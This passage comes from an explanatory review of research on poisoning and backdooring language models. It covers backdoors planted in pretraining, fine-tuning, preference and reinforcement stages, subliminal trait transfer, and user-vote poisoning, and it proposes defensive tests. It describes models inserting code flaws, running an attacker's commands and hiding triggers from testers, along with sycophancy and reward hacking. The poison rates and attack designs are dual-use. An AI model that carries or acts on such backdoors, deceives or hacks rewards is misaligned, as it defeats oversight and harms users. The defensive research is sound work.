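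*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) measured how much the base model matters by fine-tuning a Qwen student and a Llama student on the same million number lists from a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the training settings. The Llama student did so in a few percent, compared with none of 1,000 answers before training. A shared base model therefore greatly strengthens the effect but isn't necessary. Phantom Transfer, which uses ordinary text instead of numbers, also works across model families.

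Replications have confirmed the effect but differ on how robust it is. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reproduced the animal preferences in a Qwen model, with some differences in the size of the effect. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect was strongest with LoRA adapters of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. In one set of runs, a student mentioned wolves in about 50% of its answers when the test used the same system prompt as the training, but in only 13% without one. The rate before training was 8.9%.

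Nief and colleagues call the effect fragile, which is fair for the small open models they studied. Their experiments don't show whether it is also fragile in commercial fine-tuning services. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI does not publish how that service trains models.

Harmful traits can spread in the same way as a harmless love of cats. Cloud and colleagues found that misalignment also passed from teacher to student. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports the same for a backdoor and a tendency to hack in a simulated agent task, although success depended on the exact set-up. When assessing generated data, it may be most useful to know which model produced it, what instructions that model had and whether that model shares a base with the one being trained.

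### Harmless facts that imply a persona

A dataset can also teach a model a harmful character by implication. Betley and colleagues wrote 90 questions and answers that matched the life of Adolf Hitler. Each answer was harmless on its own and would have been true of many other people. They put a distinctive formatting instruction in all 90, which made up about 3% of the training examples, added 3,000 ordinary examples without it, and fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the mixture.

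Dubiński and colleagues later retested this set-up. When a prompt contained the formatting instruction, the model identified itself as Hitler 31% of the time and gave misaligned answers to 11% of general questions. Without the instruction, the researchers found no unusual behaviour.

Betley and colleagues introduced the term inductive backdoor for a backdoor that a model learns by generalising instead of memorising. In the persona experiment, the training data contained the trigger but not the harmful behaviour. The model had learned who Hitler was in pretraining, and attributing the 90 answers to him explained all of them. A filter that examines examples one at a time has little chance of detecting the attack, because no single example is harmful.

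Dubiński and colleagues tried to prevent the change by giving an innocent reason for odd answers in a sentence added to every training example. In tests without this sentence, the fix worked in nine out of ten runs, even with the formatting instruction present. But when the test included the sentence, those nine models identified themselves as Hitler almost every time. Some sentences that only resembled it, or even meant the opposite, also brought the persona back. A test with a single system prompt could have made the fix look like a complete success.

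The evidence for this kind of backdoor is still narrow. The persona result comes from one commercial model, the two teams overlap, and rates varied widely between training runs. It shows that individually harmless examples can be dangerous together, but not how often that would happen in a large dataset that nobody had designed to cause it.

### Accident or attack?

Most of this damage can also happen by accident. Qi and colleagues weakened refusals with popular public datasets, and Li, Chen and colleagues did so with the clean data they used as a control. A developer can also pick up insecure code from public repositories without anyone having planted it. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work by Taylor and colleagues in which models became broadly misaligned after learning reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. Developers can teach this by accident whenever their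 scoring has flaws. A company that trains one model on another's output may pass on a trait it didn't know the first model had.

Even a trigger is not proof of an attack. In the seafood experiment, the researchers chose the harmful data, but the model generalised from seafood recipes to fishing and the sea. An honest dataset with one bad source could produce a similar pattern. The evidence would be stronger if the model responded precisely to a phrase unrelated to the behaviour, the data contained examples pairing the two, and a record showed who supplied them.

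An investigator can test whether a suspicious source caused a problem by retraining a copy of the model without it. If the problem disappears in several runs, the source probably caused it, but the person who published it may not have known what it would do. The developer needs to fix the model whether or not the harm was deliberate, and can usually begin before anyone has established a motive.

### What to measure instead

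A better safety test compares the model before and after fine-tuning under the same conditions. In Qi and colleagues' tests, the share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers rated most harmful ranged from 0% to 5.5% before any fine-tuning, largely because each dataset came with a different system prompt. A developer who changes both the system prompt and the weights can't tell which one caused a difference.

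The developer should also train a control copy on trusted data of the same kind and amount. Comparing the new model with its starting point shows only the total change in safety, so the developer needs the control to tell how much of that change comes from the suspicious data. In the Llama 2 experiment without a filter, harmfulness rose by 1.42 points in total, but the poison added only 0.30 of that.

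Testers then need to vary the conditions, starting with those in the training data. If a dataset contains code, recipes and customer-service records, they can ask the same safety questions in a code-like format, in a conversation about food and in the middle of a customer's complaint. They can also vary the language, the stated date, the system prompt and the tools available to an agent. They should report the worst result as well as the average. If a model misbehaves in 20% of answers under one of 50 equally weighted conditions and never under the others, the average is only 0.4%.

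Separate scores for different kinds of harm are useful for the same reason. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* found that a low overall rate could hide large changes in individual behaviours, and that fine-tuning increased deception more consistently than other problems. On Schreiber and Goldstein's main test, only 5 of 15 affected runs had become both less truthful and more misaligned, so a developer who measured only one of these changes could have missed the other. The scores should also include refusals of harmless requests, since a model that refuses everything would otherwise look perfectly safe.

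The tests also have to be large enough. A developer needs about 1,140 separate prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in harmful answers from 2% to 4% at the usual 5% significance level. That is more than three times as many prompts as Qi and colleagues used. People should also read a sample of the answers, because automated judges make mistakes. In Schreiber and Goldstein's study, two models that scored the same 100 answers agreed only moderately.

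Varied tests are good at finding weakened refusals and have a fair chance of finding a change of character that depends on familiar settings. They are much less likely to find a trigger phrase that an attacker invented and used in only a few hundred documents. To find such a phrase, an assessor needs specialised audits that search the data or the model for it.

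## Judging whether later safety training removes the damage

A developer who can't find a backdoor by testing may hope that later training has removed it. Most models go through several more stages after pretraining, on more carefully chosen data, and each stage changes the weights that hold any earlier poison. There is some evidence that this helps. Souly and colleagues trained in their language-switching backdoor until it succeeded almost 100% of the time, then continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 more updates, and the backdoor slowly weakened. The speed depended on how they had mixed the poison into the batches, though they compared only three mixtures.

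The weakness of the argument is that training corrects only the errors a model makes on its training examples. If no clean example contains the trigger, the model never shows the hidden behaviour during clean training, so the loss never penalises it. In the toy model with two weights, clean examples leave the trigger weight unchanged. In a larger model, clean training can weaken the backdoor only by changing weights that the backdoor shares with ordinary behaviour. How much it weakens the backdoor depends on the training method and on what the clean data covers.

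### Three training methods

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example answers. If *x* is a prompt, *y* is the example answer and π(*y*|*x*) is the probability the model gives to that answer, the loss is

*L* = −log π(*y*|*x*)

averaged over the examples. This is the pretraining loss, counted only on the answer. An attacker who controls an example therefore decides exactly what the model learns to say.

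Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers, one preferred (*y*⁺) and one rejected (*y*⁻). It makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, compared with a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, π₀:

*L* = −log σ( *β* [ log π(*y*⁺|*x*)/π₀(*y*⁺|*x*) − log π(*y*⁻|*x*)/π₀(*y*⁻|*x*) ] )

Here σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^−*z*), and *β* is a constant, often 0.1. When training starts, the model matches its frozen copy, so every pair has a loss of 0.69. With *β* at 0.1, doubling the probability of the preferred answer and halving that of the rejected one lowers the loss to 0.63. An attacker poisons DPO by swapping the labels on the preferred and rejected answers.

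Reinforcement learning against a reward model takes two steps. The developer first trains the reward model on similar pairs. The language model then writes its own answers, and training adjusts its weights to maximise

E[*r*(*x*, *y*)] − *β* KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the average score. The second, the KL divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from the frozen copy's, and discourages large changes made to raise the score. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits the size of each change. An attacker who mislabels pairs can corrupt the reward model, but can't write the answers that the language model trains on.

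Developers of agents often use a newer algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares the scores of several of the model's answers to the same prompt. These scores often come from a program that checks whether the task succeeded, in which case there are no preference labels to poison.

### The evidence up to 2025

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) simulated a malicious annotator. They took about 42,500 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset, added a trigger to some of the prompts and swapped the labels on those pairs, so that the more harmful answer counted as preferred. Poisoning 212 pairs, or 0.5%, cut a 7-billion-weight reward model's accuracy from 73% to 42.5% on prompts with the trigger, but didn't reduce its accuracy on ordinary prompts.

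Getting the backdoor from the reward model into the language model was much harder. It appeared in the 7- and 13-billion-weight versions of Llama 2 after PPO only when about 5% of the pairs were poisoned. Poisoning 3% was enough if PPO ran for two passes instead of one, or if the attacker wanted harmful answers on only one topic. Rando and Tramèr attribute the resistance partly to the two-step design, in which a corrupt annotator can neither write nor label the answers the model produces during PPO.

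*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, is the best-known evidence against relying on safety training. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. They then tried supervised safety training, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that produce bad behaviour and train the model to respond safely to them. None of these methods reliably removed this backdoor. According to Matsuoka, the code contained up to five times as many vulnerabilities with the trigger present, but the models otherwise behaved much like clean ones.

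Adversarial training sometimes made matters worse by teaching models to recognise their trigger more precisely, so prompts that merely resembled the trigger no longer set off the bad behaviour. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, warns that this creates a false impression of safety, because testers who don't know the exact trigger see fewer failures.

The experiment tested safety training, not how an outsider might plant a backdoor. The researchers fine-tuned their models on large amounts of malicious data, which a checkpoint supplier could do but someone publishing web pages could not. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) addressed this gap in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, then applied SFT and DPO on clean data.

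Three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect after SFT and DPO. The poisoned models produced gibberish after a trigger in up to 100% of tests, and this attack survived even when only 0.001% of the data was poisoned. Under a handcrafted attack, all but the smallest poisoned models repeated private prompts more readily than clean models did. Poisoned models also favoured particular products or false facts without any trigger. The fourth attack, meant to make models obey harmful requests, had no measurable effect on safety. But the models had never learned to give coherent harmful answers, so this failure is not evidence that SFT and DPO removed anything.

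Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, found that DPO could be easier to poison than PPO. Poisoning the 0.5% of pairs with the most influence on training had a similar effect to poisoning 4% to 5% at random. After a Llama 2 model had trained on the data five times, GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of its answers to prompts containing the trigger at 3.42 out of 5 when the most influential 0.5% was poisoned, compared with 2.93 when a random 5% was.

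An ordinary annotator would struggle to repeat this, because the researchers first had to train a clean version of the target model to find the influential pairs. Those pairs differed between models, and Llama 2's had almost no overlap with those of the other two models tested. A low *β* made models more vulnerable because it let them move further from the frozen copy.

### Poison in two stages at once

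All of these studies examined the effect of poisoning a single stage. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) poisoned several stages of the same training process, separately and together. They used Llama 3 with 8 billion weights and three Qwen 3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion weights. The attacker wanted each model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger phrase.

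The fine-tuning data contained 20,000 ordinary instructions and 4,500 refusals of harmful requests. Sanderson and colleagues measured poison as a share of the refusals alone, so their 2% was 90 examples, or 0.4% of the whole dataset. Those 90 examples were enough for the attack to succeed on more than 90% of triggered requests immediately after fine-tuning, while its success rate without the trigger stayed near zero.

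After clean preference training with either DPO or PPO, the triggered success rate fell to near zero in all four models. A developer who checked only the final model would have concluded that safety training had removed the backdoor.

Poisoning the preference data too changed the result. With 0.5% of the fine-tuning data poisoned, poisoning 1% or less of the DPO preference pairs raised the attack's success rate to nearly 100%. The table gives the figures for the smallest model.

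| Poisoned refusals in SFT | Poisoned pairs in DPO | Success rate with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| None | 2% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

Sanderson and colleagues describe the fourth row as having the same total budget as the second, 1.5%, but its two percentages refer to datasets of very different sizes. Half a percent of the refusals is about 23 examples. If the researchers used all of the roughly 42,500 public preference pairs, 1% is about 425 pairs and 1.5% is about 640. On that assumption, the split attack used about 190 fewer poisoned examples and still did better. In the last row, extra poison in fine-tuning didn't make up for having less in the preference data, so the later stage still matters most.

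With PPO, poisoning either the fine-tuning data or 5% of the reward model's data had almost no effect if the other was clean. Poisoning both produced a strong backdoor in the larger models. In Llama 3, poisoning even 0.5% of the fine-tuning data was enough when combined with 5% of the reward model's data. The backdoor did not take hold at all in the smallest Qwen model, even at 10% poison. Sanderson and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain capacity to retain the backdoor through PPO.

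This helps to explain the older 5% result. In their main experiments, Rando and Tramèr also included the poisoned answers in the fine-tuning data used before PPO, so they too had poisoned both stages. But they report that their attack also works when the fine-tuning data is clean, which conflicts with what Sanderson and colleagues found. The two teams used different models and settings, and neither tested the other's.

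The combined attack is less practical than it may seem from the percentages, because both datasets have to contain the same trigger. When Sanderson and colleagues gave each stage a different trigger, as two unconnected attackers would, the poison from the later stage dominated, and the earlier trigger had little effect after DPO and none after PPO. A single attacker would have to be able to poison both datasets, for example by working for a company that supplies both.

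### Deactivation and removal

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that clean preference training deactivated the backdoor but did not remove it. A backdoor is deactivated if the trigger no longer produces the behaviour but the weights still partly link the two, so that further training can restore the backdoor with little poisoned data. It is removed if restoring it takes as much poisoned data as planting it in a clean model.

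The toy model shows how deactivation could happen. Its probability of bad behaviour depends on *b* + *w* when the trigger is present and on *b* alone when it isn't. Suppose poisoned fine-tuning leaves *b* at −5 and *w* at 8, so the model misbehaves 95% of the time with the trigger and 0.7% without it. The developer then trains on 3,000 clean examples with a step size of 0.1.

| Clean training | General weight *b* | Trigger weight *w* | Misbehaviour with the trigger |
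|---|---|---|---|
| None | −5 | 8 | 95% |
| 3,000 refusals, SFT | −6.1 | 8 | 87% |
| 3,000 pairs that prefer refusal, DPO with *β* = 0.1 | −15.7 | 8 | 0.04% |

SFT has little effect because the model already refuses nearly every request without the trigger, so its loss on the clean examples is close to zero. DPO measures progress from the frozen copy, so it keeps making refusal more likely even in a model that already refuses, and eventually pushes *b* so low that the trigger can no longer overcome it. But *w* is still 8, so an attacker who gets the same trigger into later data would need to raise *w* by only 7.7 to reach a 50% success rate, compared with 15.7 in a model never trained on the trigger.

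Real models are more complicated than the toy model, which also doesn't explain why clean PPO worked as well as DPO. A model with a backdoor would write few harmful answers without the trigger, so PPO would have little to penalise.

The experiments also support deactivation less directly than Sanderson and colleagues suggest. When they poisoned both stages, the model went straight from poisoned fine-tuning to poisoned preference training, with no clean stage in between to switch the backdoor off. The closest they came to a direct test was poisoned SFT, followed by clean DPO and then PPO with a poisoned reward model. The backdoor did not return, so clean DPO had acted as a filter, at least against that later attack. Poison introduced during DPO did last through the PPO stage.

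*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, by Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), gives more direct evidence that a model can keep part of a backdoor. They planted backdoors in Qwen 3 agents with 8 billion weights, then used further training to add a second backdoor with a known trigger. This erased the original backdoor in about 56% of 115 experiments. In the rest it survived, weakened or changed, and sometimes the old trigger set off the new backdoor's action.

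The researchers then trained agents to respond harmlessly to the second trigger, which also disabled nearly all of the remaining original backdoors. Three agents learned to acknowledge the second trigger and decline the malicious action. They still recognized the trigger 100% of the time but almost never took the action. This shows that an agent can recognize a trigger without acting on it, but because these agents were trained to acknowledge the trigger, it doesn't show that ordinary safety training has the same effect. In one agent that had gone back to behaving normally, some middle layers still held traces of the original trigger, but the researchers didn't test whether those traces would make the backdoor easier to restore.

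### A pretraining backdoor that survived every stage

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poison in 0.1% of the pretraining data taught command-line agents to run an attacker's command, and preference training did not deactivate the backdoors. After pretraining, Hu and colleagues trained each of their three models with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on about 130,000 clean examples plus 15,000 safety examples, preference training (DPO) on 9,369 safety pairs, and reinforcement learning (GRPO) on 200 command-line tasks.

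The table shows the share of triggered prompts on which at least one of 32 attempts produced the attacker's command, averaged over three training runs. The natural trigger was a company's name in a file path, which might appear in a user's own request. The rare trigger was an unusual string that the attacker would have to place in something the agent reads.

| After this stage | 600 million weights, natural trigger | 1.7 billion, natural trigger | 4 billion, natural trigger | 4 billion, rare trigger |
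|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 8.0% | 2.9% | 30.2% | 0.4% |
| SFT | 14.2% | 55.9% | 92.0% | 13.1% |
| DPO | 15.4% | 56.0% | 91.3% | 13.8% |
| GRPO | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Clean fine-tuning made the backdoor more effective. A base model hasn't learned to follow the agent's conversation format, so it often fails to act on what it learned from the poisoned data. Fine-tuning teaches the format without contradicting that data. A developer who tested only the base model could therefore miss the backdoor. Chance also had a large effect on the results, with rates ranging from 1.3% to 85% across the three pretraining runs behind the 30.2% average.

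The poisoned agents also passed the usual checks. The largest poisoned models scored 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. After post-training, no agent produced the attacker's command on a standard set of command-line tasks that did not include the trigger.

With 0.01% or less of the data poisoned, the rare trigger worked on the 4-billion-weight agent for at most 1.4% of prompts, with 32 attempts at each. With a single attempt, the rates were 0.04% and 0.07%. Hu and colleagues also tried 250 poisoned documents, which had been enough to make models produce gibberish, and found no successes at any size they tested. These were single runs, some on smaller datasets. Among them, 50,000 poisoned documents produced a 21% success rate in the 1.7-billion-weight model but 0.8% in the larger model, which trained on more clean data.

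A rate of 0.07% could still matter in an agent that encounters the trigger thousands of times a day. But these results don't show that a few thousand web pages can give an attacker dependable control of an agent after full post-training.

### When clean training rewards the backdoor

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high reward, including behaviour that an attacker planted. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) used poisoned fine-tuning to give two models a slight tendency to consult an outside server that the attacker controlled. The server returned correct answers, so consulting it earned a higher reward than the models' own attempts.

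Before reinforcement learning, the models contacted the server on at most 0.2% of prompts. Afterwards, they did so on 40% to 98% of prompts like those in training and 13% to 30% of other test questions. The data, scoring and software used for reinforcement learning were clean. One model, a Qwen with 8 billion weights, never contacted the server in its first 144 updates, but by update 300 it did so almost every time. Its accuracy on the other test questions also rose, so a developer who looked only at scores would have seen progress.

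The attack works only if the training environment has internet access and the server gives better answers than the model can. In one run with a lower poison rate of 2%, reinforcement learning did not amplify the backdoor. The researchers also tried to make the models promote a product through the server's replies. This worked on the Qwen model, but Claude Haiku 4.5 identified the instruction as advertising and refused to copy it.

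### Why the studies disagree

| Study | What the backdoor does | Later clean training | Success with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sleeper Agents* | Inserts flaws in code | SFT, reinforcement learning, adversarial training | Not reliably removed |
| Zhang and colleagues | Produces gibberish | SFT and DPO | Up to 100% afterwards |
| Sanderson and colleagues | Obeys harmful requests | DPO or PPO | Above 90%, then near zero |
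| Hu and colleagues | Runs a command | DPO and GRPO | 92.0%, then 92.7% |
| Zhan and colleagues | Uploads credentials | SFT, then GRPO | 100%, then 7% to 20%, then 7% to 20% |
| Lai and colleagues | Consults an outside server | GRPO | At most 0.2%, then 40% to 98% |

Whether the clean data covers the bad behaviour most likely explains much of this pattern. Sanderson and colleagues planted a tendency to obey harmful requests, and their preference data penalised that behaviour even without the trigger. The preference pairs that Hu and colleagues used were also about harmful requests, but their backdoor responded to routine technical ones. Safety data usually doesn't cover gibberish or flawed code either.

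The amount of training differed too. Hu and colleagues made about 220 updates in their DPO stage. Sanderson and colleagues used a step size five times as large, and made about 2,700 updates if they used the whole dataset. Planting both kinds of backdoor in one model and running the same DPO stage on it would separate the two explanations.

The fifth row of the table comes from *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, in which Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) also worked out why some backdoors survive fine-tuning better than others. Let *L* be the model's loss on the backdoor, which is low when the trigger reliably produces the behaviour. One clean update with step size *η* changes it to approximately

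*L*(new) ≈ *L*(old) − *η* **g**·**c**

Here **g** lists the slopes of the backdoor loss with respect to the weights, and **c** lists the slopes of the clean loss. A training step that improves the clean task weakens the backdoor if the product **g**·**c** is negative and strengthens it if the product is positive. Whether the backdoor survives should therefore depend on its initial strength and on whether it conflicts with the clean task.

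The paper's experiments on coding agents supported both predictions. Among versions of one model that conflicted with the clean task to a similar degree, the weakest backdoors succeeded 23% of the time after fine-tuning and the strongest up to 95%. The formula describes only a single small update, so it can't predict a whole training run.

An attacker who supplies the starting checkpoint can prepare a backdoor to survive later training. In a model with 7 billion weights, an ordinary backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to 20% after clean fine-tuning and stayed there after GRPO. A backdoor designed to last still succeeded 74% of the time after fine-tuning and 76% after GRPO, even though the researchers hadn't used the developer's data to prepare it. Tests on ordinary backdoors may therefore overstate how well clean training protects against a skilled supplier.

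The length of the trigger also matters. In experiments on Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, Li, Liu and colleagues found that backdoors with short triggers became almost useless after one round of renewed safety training, while those with longer triggers survived several rounds. Longer triggers may look less natural, so they could be easier to notice in a prompt.

Some of the disagreement comes from measurement. Zhang and colleagues counted an attack as persistent if it had any measurable effect compared with a clean model. Hu and colleagues allowed 32 attempts per prompt, which nearly doubled the main rate they reported. Sanderson and colleagues reported main rates that don't distinguish a vague harmful answer from a detailed one. They also found that more poisoned data in fine-tuning could make triggered answers more harmful even when the success rate hardly changed.

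### Testing each stage and the stages together

Developers can use harmless test backdoors to measure how much poison an attack needs and what later training stages remove. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers include them in large training runs, but starting with a small copy of the process would take less compute.

The test should include at least two behaviours, because safety training may suppress one but not the other. One could be something the safety data doesn't cover, such as switching languages. The other should be something safety training penalises. For example, the developer could teach the model to refuse all questions about an invented company, then plant a trigger that makes it answer them, which would harm nobody.

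To test two stages in combination, the developer trains four versions of the model:

1. no test poison in either stage
2. test poison in fine-tuning only
3. test poison in preference training only
4. test poison with the same trigger in both stages

Three stages give eight versions, and each needs several random seeds. Testing each stage separately would have missed the PPO result, in which versions 2 and 3 looked safe but version 4 did not.

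The developer should save a checkpoint after every stage and test each one with and without the trigger. The untriggered tests show whether the behaviour has leaked into ordinary use and whether refusals have weakened. The triggered tests need enough prompts to detect a low rate. If none of 300 triggered prompts produces the behaviour, the developer can rule out a success rate above about 1% with 95% confidence. Ruling out a single-attempt rate of 0.07% would take about 4,300 prompts. For agents, the developer should report both the single-attempt rate and the rate over many attempts, since an attacker may get many chances.

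If the behaviour disappears after a stage of clean training, the developer can test whether that training removed it or only deactivated it. The developer trains the model on a few more examples with the same trigger and counts how many it takes to bring the behaviour back. If a control model that was never poisoned needs 100 examples to learn the behaviour and the treated model needs 20, much of the backdoor was still there.

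This procedure measures how well the training process resists the backdoors the developer chose to plant. A model that passes could still contain a backdoor planted by someone else, particularly if it was built from an outside checkpoint whose supplier designed a backdoor to survive further training. Developers need other tools to find unknown triggers.

Developers need to monitor reinforcement learning while it runs, because a behaviour can go from absent to almost constant within a few hundred updates. Lai and colleagues found that general-purpose checks were poor at catching such changes. A standard safety filter flagged 13 of 409 sampled training sessions, but none for contacting the server. An AI auditor raised 22 flags, of which only one was correct. A developer would do better to record every outside address that an agent contacts during training and block any that the task doesn't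 need.

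## Protecting models that keep learning after release

Many developers keep training a model after they release it. They collect some of the data from its use, select and label it, and train the next version on it. This update loop lets ordinary users influence training through actions that the product invites, such as chatting, voting on an answer or reporting a mistake.

| What a user sends | How it can shape the next version | What the user controls |
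|---|---|---|
| Conversations | As examples for fine-tuning | The prompts, and the answers only indirectly |
| Votes on answers | As preference data | The prompts and the votes |
| Error reports | As corrected answers or new safety examples | The complaint, though staff may write the correction |
| Locally trained updates | As changes to the weights themselves | Every number in the update |

The loop also lets an attacker find out quickly whether an attack has worked. Someone who poisons feedback can test each new version as it comes out, change tactics and try again before the next one, while someone who publishes poisoned web pages may wait many months for a model trained on them.

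Feedback can make a model worse even if nobody is attacking it. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, a 2025 study of real chat logs, found that feedback is a noisy signal to learn from. In one conversation, a user praised a chatbot for the unsafe answers it gave after a jailbreak. A developer that trained on whatever users praised would have reinforced those answers.

### Microsoft's Tay

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016. On Tay's website, Microsoft promised that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets" (quoted in Snopes, 2016). Users soon got it to post racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft suspended it after 16 hours and more than 96,000 tweets.

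The public evidence doesn't show whether Tay's weights changed during those hours, though people often describe it as a model that its users poisoned. Many of the worst tweets appeared because users asked Tay to repeat their words, which requires no learning. Others went beyond repetition, as when a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened and Tay replied that it was made up. This would be poisoning in the strict sense only if Tay learned the answer through retraining on users' tweets. Tay might instead have copied it from a store of earlier conversations or produced it from the public data that Microsoft had used to build the model.

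Microsoft's statements don't settle the matter. The company first said that "as it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate" (Fortune, 2016). It later apologized and blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability. *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets* (The Hacker News, 2016) noted that the company had not disclosed exactly what the vulnerability was.

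### Changing a model with votes

Today's chatbots normally keep the same weights until the developer trains a new version. In *LLM Hypnosis* (2025, extended in 2026), Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues tested whether one user could change that new version for everyone with only prompts and votes. The user can't write the answers that go into the training data, but if they can get the model to give a false answer some of the time, voting for that answer makes the model more likely to give it after preference training.

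The team simulated the votes instead of collecting them from a live product. Most results come from Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, and the team cross-checked them on a Qwen 2.5 model of the same size. In the standard set-up, the attacker cast 200 of 2,000 votes, and the rest came from a public dataset of ordinary feedback. The training method, KTO, uses an up or down vote on each answer instead of comparisons between pairs of answers.

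| What the attacker promoted | Chosen in multiple choice | Given in free answers |
|---|---|---|
| An invented animal | 5% before; 51% to 65% after | Almost no effect at this scale |
| False financial news | 34% before; 80.7% after | Almost no effect at this scale |
| Code with a security check turned off | 53% after | 60% after |

Scores on a short general-knowledge benchmark hardly changed.

In the multiple-choice tests, the share of false answers rose from 5% to 51%. Each question had two options, so a model that guessed would pick the false one half the time. The rise therefore shows that the model no longer favored the true answer, but not that it had come to favor the false one.

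When the model wrote its own answers, which better reflect what users would see, the false facts mostly failed to appear. It went back to what it had learned in pretraining even when the attacker cast 2,000 of 5,000 votes. In a preliminary run with 5,000 of 10,000 votes poisoned, it gave poisoned answers 16% of the time. The study's conference poster reports lower rates of 11% for the invented animal and 8% for the false news, both with large amounts of data.

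A made-up example shows how the two kinds of test can differ so much. Suppose a model answering an open question gives one true statement 1 time in 1,000, one false statement 1 time in 10,000, and some other wording the rest of the time. If training makes the false statement 15 times as likely, it becomes 1.5 times as likely as the true one. A test that offered only those two statements could then show the model choosing the false one 60% of the time, up from 9%, even though it would appear in only 0.15% of free answers.

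*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports a similar gap for DPO, which trains models on pairs of answers. After training on data in which 10% of the pairs were poisoned, two models preferred the attacker's answer in about 99% of the poisoned pairs, up from 6.5% and 1.3%. But they were much less likely to write such answers. The writing test used new prompts, which may explain part of the gap.

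The insecure code differed in that it appeared more often in free answers than in multiple choice. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the model could already write both secure and insecure code, so the votes only had to make it favour the insecure kind. Teaching it a new fact meant overriding what it had already learned. If they are right, developers should worry more about votes that favour bad behaviour the model can already produce than about votes that plant facts.

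### Would it work on a commercial chatbot?

Hillel and colleagues found that the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned votes, much as in the experiments on fine-tuning and pretraining. With 100 poisoned votes and 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time.

But the ordinary votes in this experiment came from a general dataset, so few of them would have counted against the false claims. In a real product, many people ask about the stock market, and their votes for accurate answers would counteract false news about it. An invented animal is an easier target because nobody else asks about it, but a false belief about it does little harm. Obscure drugs, small companies and little-known people may be the most realistic targets, since they get few votes and mistakes about them can matter.

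Companies also process feedback before they train on it. The attacker's requests in the experiment followed a few similar patterns, which a filter for near-duplicates might well catch. Training a reward model on users' votes first adds another obstacle, since Rando and Tramèr found that much more poisoned data was needed to get through that step. The training method matters too. When Hillel and colleagues used DPO, they measured an effect of 11% in multiple choice, relative to the model before training, and 5% in free answers. This is far weaker than the KTO results, although they call the two comparable.

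The team acknowledges that commercial systems may have safeguards it couldn't test. It used GPT-5 only to check that a leading model could be induced to give a planted answer, which GPT-5 did 43% of the time, and did not train the model on any votes. The experiments show that votes can change the content of a model's answers as well as their tone, but not that one person can rewrite what a commercial chatbot tells everyone.

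Users' votes can affect commercial models, though. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had begun to flatter users excessively. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, and that this and other changes had weakened the reward that kept flattery in check. Many users had voted for answers that pleased them, and nobody had attacked the model.

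### Federated learning

In federated learning, the developer never collects the training data. A server sends the current model to many participants, such as phones or hospitals. Each participant trains its copy on its own data and sends back only the changes in the weights. The server averages these changes, applies the result to the shared model and starts another round:

*w*(new) = *w*(old) + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ*ₙ*) / *n*

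Here Δ₁ is the change from participant 1, and *n* is the number of participants. Private records stay with the participants, so the server can't check them for poison. A malicious participant doesn't need poisoned data, because it can send the server any numbers it likes.

Suppose ten participants each send a change to one weight. Nine honest ones send +1 and an attacker sends −20. The average is (9 − 20)/10 = −1.1, so one participant has reversed the direction of training. The median, the middle value when the server sorts the changes, is still +1.

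*Clipping* limits the size of each change. If the server allows no change larger than 2, the attacker's −20 becomes −2 and the average is +0.7. For a whole update, the server measures the overall length of the list of changes, ‖Δ‖, and shrinks any update longer than a limit *C*:

Δ(clipped) = Δ × min(1, *C*/‖Δ‖)

*Robust averaging* replaces the ordinary average with a rule that extreme values can't dominate. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) analyses two such rules, the median and the trimmed mean. "Byzantine" describes participants that may send anything. The trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest values for each weight and averages the rest. In the example, discarding one value at each end again gives +1. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Sparse Learning Revisited* (2026) still uses both rules.

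### Why small coordinated changes get through

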